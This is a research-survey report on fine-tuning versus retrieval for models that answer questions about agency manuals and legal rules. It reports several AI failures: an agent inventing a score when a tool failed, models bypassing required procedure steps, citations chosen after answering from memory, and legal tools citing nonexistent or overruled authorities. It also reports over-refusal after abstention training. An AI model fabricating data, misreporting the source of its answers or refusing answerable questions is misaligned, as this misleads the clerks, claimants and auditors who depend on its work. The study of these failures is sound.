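A replication on newer models suggests that learning unfamiliar facts makes a model forget familiar ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, used two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested them on other HighlyKnown facts. In the smallest model, test accuracy peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. Accuracy stayed at about 96 per cent when the researchers left out the Unknown facts.

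They then tested why this happens by teaching a model to assign invented places to real countries. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. A million name-like places lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points from its peak, while the identifiers never lowered it by more than 4, even at that scale. Both kinds should have done similar harm if the model had merely picked up a habit of answering without a basis, or if new facts had displaced old ones for lack of room.

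Kaplan and colleagues explain the difference with the same kind of vectors that retrieval uses. If the model represents a new subject by a vector $k_{\text{new}}$ and an old subject by $k_{\text{old}}$, then learning a fact about the new subject shifts the model's scores for answers about the old one by an amount proportional to

$$\eta\,(k_{\text{new}} \cdot k_{\text{old}})$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, because the two names have similar vectors. Names that were partly scrambled produced intermediate amounts of forgetting, as the theory predicts. The researchers claim only that it predicts which facts will do more harm, not how much.

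Some evidence still supports the guessing explanation. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3 4B on ordinary instruction-tuning data. Before training, they broke each answer in the data into separate claims and asked the model several questions about each one to see whether it could recall the claim. In their main experiment, rewriting the answers to leave out claims the model could not recall raised the share of supported claims in its biographies of real people from 36.0 to 56.2 per cent. However, the model refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies, compared with 4 after ordinary training, and made about half as many supported claims in total.

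A second experiment varied only the share of known claims in the training answers. Every version had 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals.

| Known claims in training (%) | Claims supported, varied topics (%) | Claims supported, biographies (%) | Supported claims, biographies | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84.7 | 51.8 | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50 | 78.7 | 39.5 | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0 | 79.0 | 39.1 | 3,680 | 4 |

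All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose other answers stayed within its knowledge refused often. Training on a mixture of known and unknown claims was about as harmful as training on unknown claims alone. The original conjecture predicts roughly this result, because examples that require unfamiliar facts would teach a model to answer even when it doesn't know, and a few hundred refusals would not outweigh them. However, the answers in the three versions differed somewhat in how many claims they contained, and the researchers ran this test on only one underlying model.

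*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) found that models expressed uncertainty less often after LoRA training on new facts, and in some cases favoured answers over-represented in the data. If most waiting periods in a manual are 10 days, a model trained on it might answer "10 days" for the exceptions too.

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts seems to cause both forgetting and guessing. Kaplan and colleagues measured what happened to facts the model already knew, while Becker and colleagues mostly observed it answering questions about people it knew little about, so their results do not conflict.

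### When a whole kind of fact is new

The amount of new material matters less than one might expect. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts about 2,000 of them, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of those 2,000 and tested it on the other half. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, they replaced one kind of fact, such as fields of study, with facts about people the model had never encountered.

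Replacing a whole kind of fact cut accuracy on that kind by more than half. It also lowered accuracy on the other three kinds and on real questions drawn from Wikidata. When the researchers replaced only part of one kind and kept the rest, accuracy declined slowly until the new facts dominated. When they removed the rest, even a few new facts did severe damage. An agency that adds a few pages on an entirely new benefit might therefore do more harm than one that adds as many to a familiar chapter.

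The researchers traced the errors to the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next. After training on unfamiliar facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name and more to the surrounding words. With a clerk's question, it would rely more on "How long do I wait after" and less on "missed interview". Adding a penalty that held the attention layers' outputs steady during training reduced the errors, which suggests that the shift was one cause of them.

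Other evidence suggests that the damage occurs elsewhere in the network. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns stayed stable while old facts disappeared. In the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, training only the feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately, caused as much forgetting as training the whole network. The mechanism isn't settled, but these findings conflict less than they seem to, because an attention layer with fixed weights still produces different patterns when earlier layers change.

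Dang and colleagues also found that errors spread mainly between questions with similar wording. They trained the model on reasoning tasks about unfamiliar people, then tested it on variants of those tasks. Accuracy fell by 16.6 per cent on variants that shared 89 per cent of their tokens with the original but had a different meaning, and by 6.7 per cent on variants that had the same meaning but shared only 62 per cent of their tokens.

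A manual is full of near-identical wording. For example, "How long do I wait after a missed interview?" and "How long do I wait after a missed payment?" differ by one word. If the pattern holds for procedures, training on the first question could make the model answer the second incorrectly.

### Ways to reduce the harm

Early stopping avoids most of the damage in the PaLM experiment because it ends training before the model has learned most of the Unknown facts. Filtering removes those facts from the training data. Both methods make sense if the agency wants to teach tone or document reading, but not if it wants the model to learn clause 12.4. Early stopping may also protect less when a whole kind of fact is new, since Dang and colleagues saw large losses after only three passes.

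Freezing part of the network can also stop the model from learning new facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, the model kept 93 per cent of the old facts but learned only 1 per cent of the new ones. When they trained all the layers, it learned 95 per cent of the new facts and kept 78 per cent of the old ones.

In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models only on facts the models half knew (MaybeKnown), to see whether this would help them work out the Unknown ones. Only 3 per cent of Qwen2-7B's 71,855 Unknown facts moved up to MaybeKnown or better, as did 8 per cent of LLaMA3-8B's 67,324. Some of that movement was chance, since a fact can change category when the researchers repeat the test. They then trained a second time on everything that had become MaybeKnown, mixing in some HighlyKnown facts, and report that this increased the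 knowledge gained by 24 per cent. The second round still left out more than nine in ten of the Unknown facts.

Replaying familiar material lets the model continue learning. In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, it helped the model recover old facts but did not prevent the initial collapse. The order of the training data may also matter. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unfamiliar facts and saved the familiar ones, a fifth of the data, for the end. Its accuracy approached that of a model trained only on familiar facts, and was higher than when they shuffled the same facts together. They do not say that the model had fully learned the new facts by then. They describe 20 passes through the data as enough to learn most of them, but by default they used three.

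For an agency that does want the facts in the weights, the most promising method is self-distillation. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts and saved a copy. They then trained on all the facts with an added penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(\theta;\theta_1)$$

The first term is the usual loss. The second grows as the model's probabilities for each token move away from those of the saved copy $\theta_1$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With this penalty, accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points from its peak instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary training. It ended with 91 per cent of the old facts, compared with between 78 and 84 per cent for LoRA and several other ways of limiting changes to the weights. An agency therefore can't count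 on LoRA alone to protect the model's existing knowledge.

Self-distillation also worked on 15,000 examples of general instruction data, where the score fell 1.7 points from its peak, compared with 7.4 points under ordinary fine-tuning. But Kaplan and colleagues tested the model's knowledge of new facts by repeating the training questions. They did not reword the questions, and fine-tuned models have tended to fail on reworded ones.

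Another approach is to train the model to abstain. Gekhman and colleagues took the training set that was half Unknown and changed the answer to every Unknown question to "I don't know". With early stopping, the model got 36 per cent of all test questions right and 22 per cent wrong, and said it did not know on 41 per cent. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted was 61.8 per cent. The model trained on the real answers got 43 per cent of all questions right and 57 per cent wrong. For the model trained to abstain, longer training no longer lowered accuracy on attempted questions.

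An agency should usually accept that trade-off. A clerk who reads "I don't know" can open the manual, but a wrong number may go straight into a denial letter. The model does learn to abstain too often, though. Becker and colleagues trained one to stay within its knowledge and tested it on a mix of real and made-up concepts. It refused 66 per cent of the questions about made-up concepts, compared with 44 per cent after ordinary training, but 29 per cent of its refusals were of questions it should have answered. Abstention training also doesn't teach the model clause 12.4, so the agency would still need retrieval to supply it.

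### Trivia and procedures

All these experiments tested facts about people, places and other named things. A procedural rule, such as a waiting period, is tied to definitions and exceptions, and a model might learn it with less harm than it would a stranger's birthplace, but none of the experiments tested that. Dang and colleagues did include tasks that required reasoning from the facts, and unfamiliar facts did harm there too. Becker and colleagues counted procedural claims as knowledge when they filtered their training data, but they too tested accuracy with questions about named subjects. The evidence therefore applies to manuals only by analogy. The largest model in any of these experiments had 32 billion parameters.

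A model uses general knowledge of law, medicine and geography to understand a claimant's letter, and it may have learned parts of the statute, so forgetting can matter even to an agency that does not care whether its model remembers which country Milan is in. The model's old knowledge can also add unwanted information to its answers. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned model scored up to 80 per cent on questions like its training data but added information from its original training in about 40 per cent of its responses. For a benefits model, the added information might be another agency's rule.

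An agency's risk depends on how unfamiliar its manual is to the model. A public manual such as POMS has probably been in the training data of most large models, at least in part. Many of its rules would then fall into the known categories, and training on them should do little harm and might improve recall. A manual that has never left the agency's network would be almost entirely Unknown. Samsami and Sayed saw a similar contrast without any fine-tuning. Models that had no document to consult did much better on federal safety rules than on the drawings for one bridge.

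The agency can test how well the model already knows the manual by writing questions from it and sorting them as Gekhman and colleagues did. Sorting 10,000 questions takes 1.7 million answers from the model. If each answer uses 200 prompt tokens and 50 output tokens, this would cost about $680 at the prices assumed earlier, $1 per million prompt tokens and $4 per million output tokens.

The categories can be misleading for procedures. There are only a few plausible waiting periods, so a model that has learned nothing about clause 12.4 will probably give the correct one, "10 days", at least once in 160 sampled answers, and the question will count as WeaklyKnown. The HighlyKnown category is more reliable because it requires the right answer with every prompt. The test also checks answers only against the current rule. After the bulletin of 1 July, the new rule would be marked Unknown for a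 model that answers "10 days" every time, although the model has outdated information rather than none. Even a familiar public manual will therefore contain unfamiliar facts wherever the agency has recently amended it.

Many agencies have both kinds of text. SSA publishes most of POMS but withholds its data-entry instructions, which are probably a kind of fact the model has never seen. On the evidence from Dang and colleagues, those instructions are the riskiest part of the manual to train on alone. If the agency must train on them, it should mix in familiar material and then retest the model on parts of the manual it used to get right.

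The risk is much smaller if the agency trains the model to read rules that are already in the prompt. Becker and colleagues exclude claims the model can take from the prompt when they count what it has to know. If a training example supplies clause 12.4 and asks for the deadline, the model can base its answer on the clause. RAFT examples that leave out the golden document don't reduce the risk in this way, because the model has to answer without the text that contains the answer.

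## Where retrieval goes wrong on procedural questions

A model doesn't have to remember clause 12.4 if the clause is in its prompt. But the software must split the manual into passages without separating the clause from its conditions, and the search must find the right passage. The model must then apply the clause correctly and notice when the claim lacks a fact the rule requires. If each of these four steps succeeded 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the system would handle only about 66 per cent of questions correctly.

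### A clause without its conditions

Suppose chapter 12 of the invented manual opens with "This chapter applies to new claims only", three pages before clause 12.4. Software that splits the manual by length will put that sentence and the clause in different chunks. A clerk reviewing an existing award asks about a missed interview, the search returns clause 12.4, and the model quotes it accurately. The answer is still wrong, because the clause's 10-day wait doesn't apply to reviews.

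In *SOPRAG*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe this fault in industrial operating procedures, where a step separated from its heading may apply only to a different machine. They add that the right procedure often depends on something the question leaves out. For example, overheating can have several causes, each with its own procedure, and all of those procedures may be equally similar to the question.

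Their system keeps each procedure whole. A language model writes a "procedure card" for each one, with its title and a one-line summary, and the system searches these cards first. It then scores the candidates using three networks of links. One connects equipment and alarm codes to procedures, another connects symptoms to causes, and the third records the order of steps and branches. A language model decides how much weight to give each network for the question, and the system puts the best procedure in the prompt as a complete sequence of steps.

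Lin and colleagues tested the system on 250 questions in each of four industries. The table shows the percentage of times each method ranked the right procedure first and the percentage of times it ranked that procedure in the top five.

| | Documents | BM25 | Dense retrieval | SOPRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 414 | 28 / 55 | 30 / 53 | 40 / 64 |
| Liquid cooling | 53 | 45 / 70 | 38 / 75 | 46 / 78 |
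| Building management | 123 | 58 / 82 | 63 / 86 | 63 / 91 |
| Airline services | 210 | 58 / 83 | 67 / 86 | 64 / 93 |

SOPRAG was always the best at including the right procedure in its top five results, but on data centres it still missed it for 36 per cent of questions. A language model wrote the questions from the procedures, so real operators' questions might be harder. Three general-purpose systems that also search graphs of linked text ranked the right procedure first less often than BM25 in every industry. An agency should therefore not expect a graph to help unless it reflects how procedures work.

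GPT-4o gave SOPRAG's answers to the data-centre questions a perfect average score for being step-by-step, precise, concise and clear. But the search ranked the right procedure first for only 40 per cent of those questions, so the score probably reflects presentation more than correctness. Clear, well-ordered instructions for the wrong procedure could easily mislead a clerk.

### The answer in another document

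Keeping a clause whole doesn't help if the answer is in a different document. South Korean fire-safety law has four levels. An act states the principle and leaves the details to an enforcement decree, an enforcement rule and a technical standard. A question from the public tends to use the same words as the act, but the number that answers it is in the standard.

Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, built a test from 131 of these statutes and regulations, divided by article and paragraph into 4,467 passages. They took 876 real questions from a government petition portal, where fire officials had answered them and cited the law. One person asked whether an open corridor counts towards a storey's floor area. The answer helps determine whether the storey is legally "windowless" and so needs extra equipment such as sprinklers. A search readily finds the fire decree's definition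 of a windowless storey, but that definition relies on a decree under the Building Act for how to measure area.

BM25 keyword search found 23 per cent of the relevant passages in its top ten results, and the better of two embedding models found 54 per cent. That model's top fifty results contained only 73 per cent. Merging its results with BM25's lowered the top-ten figure from 54 to 50 per cent.

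Chae and colleagues tried to recover the missing passages by following citations. Their method raises the score of a passage $n$ if passages near the top of the results cite it:

$$S'(n) = S(n) + \beta\,B(n)\,(1-S(n)), \qquad B(n)=\frac{1}{\log(c_n+1)}\sum_{s\to n}\frac{S(s)}{\log(c_s+1)}$$

Here $S$ is the original similarity score, $c_n$ is the number of passages that cite $n$, $c_s$ is the number of passages that the top result $s$ cites, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose the top result, clause 12.4, scores 0.8 and cites only the definition of "days", which scores 0.3. With $\beta$ at 0.5 and natural logarithms, the definition's score rises to 0.59 if three passages cite it, but only to 0.40 if fifty do. This penalty on widely cited passages keeps very general articles from crowding the results. It would also hold back a definition of "days" that half the manual cites,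 so an agency might want to exempt its definitions.

Following citations raised the top-ten figure from 48.7 to 53.3 per cent for the weaker embedding model, but only from 53.8 to 54.7 per cent for the stronger one. The method also requires a written cross-reference, and clause 12.4 has none to chapter 20, which covers hospital stays.

### Better search without better answers

A better search may not produce better answers. In *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026) trained a search model on questions about 947 laws, standards and policy documents on artificial intelligence. On 50 test questions, its mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.64 to as much as 0.75. This measure is the average score across questions, where a question scores 1 if the first relevant passage is ranked first, a half if it is ranked second, and so on.

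The researchers then had Mistral 7B answer 300 other questions. It scored 58.1 per cent for accuracy without retrieval, 60.5 per cent with the original search and 58.0 per cent with the trained one. When they also trained Mistral on people's preferences between answers, it scored 55.9 per cent with the trained search. Differences of two or three points on 300 questions could easily be chance, so the results show no benefit from the better search, but no clear harm either. Training the search had improved only the top of the ranking, and the share of relevant passages in the top twenty fell from 59 per cent to about 50.

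GPT-5.4, a far larger model that may have been trained on many of these policies, scored 77.7 per cent without the documents or web access. Mathur and colleagues did not test it with retrieval, so their study doesn't show how much better search would help a strong model.

The errors they describe could occur at any agency. Some questions concerned recent policies missing from the collection, and the search returned related, sometimes outdated, documents instead. In several cases a stronger search made the wrong answer more confident. Countries also borrow each other's regulatory language, so the search sometimes returned a passage from the wrong country. A benefits agency would have the same problem if two benefits had nearly identical clauses on missed interviews. Questions containing exclusions also caused errors. At a benefits agency, a question about every benefit except disability will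 tend to bring up passages on disability.

### Misapplying a procedure in the prompt

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to search by putting the whole procedure in the prompt. The benchmark, developed at Amazon, has 1,811 tasks in ten areas such as patient registration and aircraft inspection. Each task requires an agent to call software tools that look up records or calculate values. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 27 per cent of tasks when it only called tools and on 48 per cent when it also wrote out its reasoning between calls.

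Behind these averages, results varied widely between tasks. When the agent wrote out its reasoning, its success rate on aircraft inspections rose from 1 to 87 per cent, but it failed every patient registration with or without this step. On one task that needed only 5 of the 25 available tools, the agent called at least one wrong tool in every run. On another, when the tool for calculating a user's trust score failed, the agent made up a score. A benefits agent might invent an interview date if the case-management system didn't respond.

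Experts' ratings of a procedure's complexity hardly predicted the agents' success, though the comparison covered only ten procedures. An agency therefore has to test even the procedures its staff find easy.

Newer models do better. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, cite success rates of 72.4 per cent for Claude 4 Opus and 63.3 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on an expanded version of the benchmark. They also found a bug in its warehouse task that means following the procedure faithfully gives the wrong answer in 41 per cent of cases, so some failures on that task may not be the models' fault.

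Schabert and Peters improved results by rewriting the procedures. They marked requirements with words such as MUST and SHOULD, named the tool for each step, and spelled out thresholds and exceptions. DeepSeek V3.2's success rate rose from 61 to 83 per cent. Adding the capitalised words alone made almost no difference in early trials. An agency could do the same with its most common procedures, provided a lawyer checks that no "should" has become a "must".

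A model can reach the correct result without following the procedure. On a task that requires checks on a business, between 31 and 49 per cent of each model's correct answers came from runs that bypassed the procedure. An agency's equivalent would be correctly denying a claim without checking whether the claimant had received notice of the interview.

To prevent this, Schabert and Peters had a server release one step at a time and wait for the model to report the result. Across twelve areas, the share of runs that reached the correct answer but bypassed the procedure fell from 2.1–4.5 per cent to 0.2–0.3 per cent. An 8-billion-parameter model became more accurate, while three larger models lost 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points of accuracy, partly because they could no longer look ahead. The test for following the procedure is lenient, since a run passes if the model calls at least half the expected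 tools. When the researchers required every expected tool, two of the larger models did better with the whole procedure in the prompt than with one step at a time.

### When the claim lacks a fact

Sometimes the correct response is to ask another question. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems recognise this in unemployment insurance. The Stanford University researchers worked with the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment, which gave them access to its training materials and its internal guide for adjudicators, the officials who decide claims.

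They wrote 250 questions about Colorado's rules and withheld between one and four critical facts from 139 of them. The right response to those 139 was "inconclusive". In one example, a worker quits within a week of a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. An adjudicator has to establish that the cut was unreasonable and that the worker objected in order to decide the claim, but the description doesn't include an objection.

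The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT 5.2 and NotebookLM, Google's tool for questions about uploaded documents. Retrieval gave all four the same statutes, regulations and official guidance. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The "detailed instructions" required the model to check every legal requirement and answer "inconclusive" if critical information was missing.

| | Complete cases | Cases missing facts | All |
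|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 8 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 | 90 | 15 | 48 |
| GPT 5.2 | 85 | 30 | 54 |
| NotebookLM | 90 | 8 | 44 |
| Sonnet 4.5, detailed instructions | 90 | 44 | 64 |
| Gemini 3, detailed instructions | 88 | 65 | 75 |
| GPT 5.2, detailed instructions | 68 | 90 | 80 |
| SPEC | 89 | 89 | 89 |

With the basic prompt, the four systems averaged 15 per cent on cases with missing facts. Sonnet 4.5 found the claimant ineligible in 94 of these 139 cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. Cases with only one fact missing were especially hard, and Sonnet and NotebookLM recognised 7 per cent of them. The basic prompt asked for a "clear determination", which probably made the models more likely to give one, but an official in a hurry might easily write the same thing.

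Better retrieval would not have fixed this fault. The systems did well on complete cases with the same legal materials, so they could generally find the law and apply it. They lacked facts about the claimant, such as whether the worker had objected, which no statute or manual contains. Even if a perfect search returned the rule on objections, the model would still have to detect that the case doesn't mention one.

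Detailed instructions helped, but they made GPT 5.2 too cautious. Its accuracy on cases with missing facts rose from 30 to 90 per cent, while its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85 to 68 per cent. Afane and colleagues then combined the detailed instructions with five published prompting methods, including step-by-step reasoning and a debate between several copies of the model. With these methods, GPT 5.2's accuracy on cases with missing facts fell to between 49 and 64 per cent. Adding an explicit instruction to look for missing facts raised it to between 84 and 96 per cent, but accuracy on complete cases dropped to between 50 and 74 per cent.

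### How the checklist works

SPEC, short for Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists, is the researchers' own method. It separates finding the requirements from deciding whether the claimant meets them. For the pay cut, it would work as follows:

1. A planning model reads the case and writes instructions for the later steps, suited to the law on pay cuts.
2. The system retrieves the relevant provisions, guidance and case law as complete passages. It may not draw any conclusions yet.
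3. A model lists what the law requires, including an unreasonable cut and an objection, without assessing the case.
4. Another model compares each requirement with the facts. It either quotes the words that satisfy the requirement or marks it "unaddressed". For unaddressed items, it judges whether the missing fact could change the outcome.
5. A supervising model reviews this work and can overturn it.
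6. If no critical gap remains, the system decides the case. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and states what to ask, in this case whether the worker objected.

Afane and colleagues write the gap as a set. If $R$ contains the requirements and $F$ the facts in the case, then

$$G=\{r\in R : F \text{ does not satisfy } r\}$$

and the system should decide only when $G$ is empty. Read literally, $G$ would also include a requirement that the claimant plainly failed, which calls for a denial, not another question. In practice, the models look for requirements that the case leaves unaddressed. They accept stated facts without demanding proof, but they don't treat silence as evidence that something didn't happen. If the claimant and the employer disagree on a decisive point, that also counts as a gap.

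SPEC raised Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on cases with missing facts from 8 per cent with the basic prompt to 89 per cent. A simpler version, in which one model did the listing, comparing and reviewing in a single pass, kept much of the gain. Its accuracy was 75 per cent on cases with missing facts and 83 per cent on complete ones.

The checklist still depends on retrieval. For a missed interview, it should include a question about hospital stays, but it will do so only if the search has found chapter 20. If the search misses that chapter, the list will still look complete and the system may deny the claim.

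Afane and colleagues made the incomplete cases by removing facts from complete ones. They did not test SPEC on the vague and contradictory statements that real claims also contain. They argue that SPEC's advantage over other methods would probably be larger in practice, because adjudicators in a related study sought more facts in 87 per cent of claims. With that mix of cases, SPEC would score 89 per cent and Sonnet 4.5 with the basic prompt only about 18. But GPT 5.2 with detailed instructions would score 87, so SPEC's lead over it would shrink from 9 points to 2. An agency should try good instructions before it builds the full system.

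Identifying missing facts may not save an experienced adjudicator any time. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial with the same Colorado department. They fine-tuned models to suggest topics for follow-up and draft questions to the claimant or employer. Adjudicators rated the system highly, and its fact-finding was better than in the historical records. However, adjudicators who used it did no better on quality or speed than those who worked without it in the same test environment. The system may have made work more consistent across adjudicators.

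### Models that run their own searches

The systems described so far mostly search once, using the clerk's question. The model can instead run further searches based on what it has found, which *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval methods, calls iterative retrieval. The further searches can use plain keyword matching, which needs no embedding model or vector index (*Is Grep All You Need?*, 2026).

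Letting the model search repeatedly can bring large gains. *AgenticRAG* (2026) tested this on BRIGHT, a set of difficult search questions. A single search ranked only 8 per cent of the relevant documents first, compared with 43 per cent when GPT-5-mini searched repeatedly and 50 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The search tool sacrificed some quality for speed, so an agency with a better tool should expect a smaller improvement. The method remained weak on questions that needed many documents, about seven on average in the hardest group. A question about a deadline needs nearly as many if the answer depends on a clause, a definition, a posting rule, a hospital exception and a bulletin.

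Search tools may also need adapting, because a model's queries differ from a person's. *Agentic-R* (2026) trained a search model for use by language models. It beat an existing search model designed for ordinary retrieval by about 3 points on questions that required several facts and about 2 points on simpler ones.

A model that controls the search must also detect when it needs to search again. Chae and colleagues tested a related ability with multiple-choice questions that required two linked passages. They withheld one passage and included the option "cannot be determined". Four open models chose it 43 to 54 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o 72 per cent. With both passages, all five answered 79 to 86 per cent of the questions correctly. Some models may have learned the missing rule in training, since they scored 56 to 67 per cent with no passages. Even so, if a model answers without detecting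 the gap, nothing prompts it to search again. These models are older than those in the search experiments, and newer ones may do better.

More searching can't supply a fact that only the claimant knows. An agent with access to the case file might find the interview date there, but if nobody had recorded whether the claimant was in hospital, the agent would still have to ask.

### Which faults fine-tuning would avoid

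A model trained on the whole manual answers a clerk's question without searching, so a poor search can't make it miss chapter 20. It may still fail to recall the chapter, which is harder to diagnose than a passage missing from the prompt. Splitting the manual carelessly is also still a risk with fine-tuning, because a training passage that separates clause 12.4 from "new claims only" could teach the model the rule without its condition.

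Fine-tuned models and retrieval systems can both misapply a rule. Fine-tuning on worked cases might reduce those errors, as it did for one of the models that Liu and colleagues trained on artificial policies, but the cases would also have to cover the rule's exceptions.

Neither method shows the model what is missing from a claim, and training it on legal text may make it less likely to notice. When Chae and colleagues continued pretraining two Qwen3 models on legal text, both models got better at answering questions with neither passage supplied and with both supplied, but worse at choosing "cannot be determined" when one passage was missing.

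An agency could train that skill by taking decided claims, removing a fact from some of them, and changing the target answer to a request for the missing fact. It should keep the complete versions in the training data, or the model may learn to ask for more information every time. Each example should also include the rules, so that the model learns to compare them with the claim.

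## Tracing an answer to a source that can be cited

In May, a clerk asks a model how long to wait after a missed interview. The model answers "10 days", and the clerk denies the claim on the eleventh day. The answer matches clause 12.4, which the agency has not yet amended. If the claimant appeals, however, the agency will have to name the rule the clerk applied and cannot give the model's output in its place.

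Section 205(b)(1) of the US Social Security Act makes this duty explicit for disability benefits. A decision that goes even partly against a claimant must discuss the evidence in understandable language and state the reasons for the decision. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court ruled that a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency relied on, so the agency's lawyers can't defend the order later on different grounds.

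In *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, de Martim (2026) derives a "duty of justification" from classical legal theory. He argues that a retrieval system should show not only the clause number but also which official acts give each provision its force. For clause 12.4, those would be the decision that issued the manual and any later act that amended or suspended the clause. The standard is theoretical, and he developed it mainly for legislation and constitutions.

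Auditors also need sources, because if a court strikes down clause 12.4, the agency will want to find every claim it denied under that clause. A retrieval system can record the passages it supplied for each answer, but a model that answers from its weights leaves no such record.

### Three properties of a citation

A citation explains an answer only if the cited text exists, supports the answer and was used to produce it. Existence is the easiest to check. If chapter 12 ends at clause 12.20, software can reject a citation to clause 12.94 by comparing it with the table of contents.

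Checking whether a citation supports an answer requires reading the cited text. Suppose the model cites clause 12.6 for the 10-day wait in an answer about interviews, but that clause covers missed medical examinations. The clause is real and may even contain the words "10 days", but it doesn't support the answer.

The third property is citation faithfulness. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) defines a citation of document $a_j$ for a statement $s$ as faithful if $a_j$ was retrieved, supports $s$, and had a causal effect on $s$. The paper uses the term "post-rationalization" for when a model answers from parametric knowledge and then picks a document that matches the answer.

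A citation can support an answer that the model did not get from the cited source. Suppose the model's original training data included a copy of the manual. The search returns clause 12.4, but the model answers "10 days" from memory and then cites the clause. Because the clause supports the answer, the clerk cannot tell this citation from a faithful one. An engineer could check by changing the clause in the prompt to 17 days and asking again. The model will answer "17 days" if it uses the clause, but will still answer "10 days, under clause 12.4" if it relies on memory.

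An unfaithful citation, one that names a clause the model didn't get its answer from, is a problem even when the answer is right. A model that correctly answers "10 days" and cites clause 12.4 this way may give the same answer in July, when the amended clause in its prompt says 14. The audit record will also list clause 12.4 as the source of an answer that came from somewhere else. The duty to give reasons, however, falls on the agency, and a clerk who reads clause 12.4 before denying the claim can truthfully give it as the reason, regardless of how the model arrived at the number.

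### Citations in commercial legal research tools

The best evidence on the first two properties comes from tools sold to lawyers. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three retrieval products in spring 2024, including one that LexisNexis had advertised as delivering "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The researchers, from Stanford and Yale, wrote or adapted 162 legal questions and copied another 40 from an existing legal benchmark and bar exam practice material. They publicly registered all 202 before the test so that they could not choose questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Seventy questions concerned differences between jurisdictions or changes in the law over time, and 22 contained a false premise.

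Lawyers on Magesh and colleagues' team graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. An answer was incomplete if the tool refused to answer, did not address the question or gave no source for its main claims. A second grader who had not seen the original grades agreed with 85 per cent of them in a sample of 48 answers. The table shows percentages of all questions.

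| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 |

GPT-4, which answered without any documents, hallucinated on 43 per cent of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval therefore helped, but the low rate for Ask Practical Law AI is misleading because the tool so often gave no usable answer. Among complete answers, its hallucination rate was 46 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for Westlaw and 21 per cent for Lexis+ AI.

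Most of the published examples cite real documents. One Lexis+ AI answer gave a California rule on searching vehicles and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overturned the rule. Another described a Missouri ban on camping on state land and cited the judgment that struck it down. Both answers could be consistent with LexisNexis's promise if it meant only that each link leads to a real case. A Westlaw answer, however, described a paragraph of the bankruptcy rules that does not exist.

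Westlaw also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out any case marked as bad law. If so, the filter hid the source of the claims most likely to be false. An agency could make the same mistake by removing superseded clauses from the list of citations but not from the prompt.

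These results are more than two years old. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have released newer products (LLRX, *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?*, 2026). Both companies disputed the findings, and Thomson Reuters said its internal tests had shown a lower rate.

A newer product has since been involved in similar errors. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer admitted that he had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, which his office acquired in August 2025, to draft two briefs. The briefs cited real authorities, but three quotations did not appear in them or anywhere else the court looked. One brief also said that the court had reversed a sentencing enhancement in an earlier case, when the court had upheld it. We can't estimate an error rate from one case, but it shows that a citation to a real authority can still mislead.

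An agency's manual is easier to cite than case law. A clause usually states its rule directly, while a judgment also contains the losing side's arguments and lower courts' decisions, which the tools sometimes mistook for the ruling. But the tools also confused higher and lower authorities, and a model could easily make the same mistake with an agency's statutes, regulations and guidance.

### Testing whether the passage produced the answer

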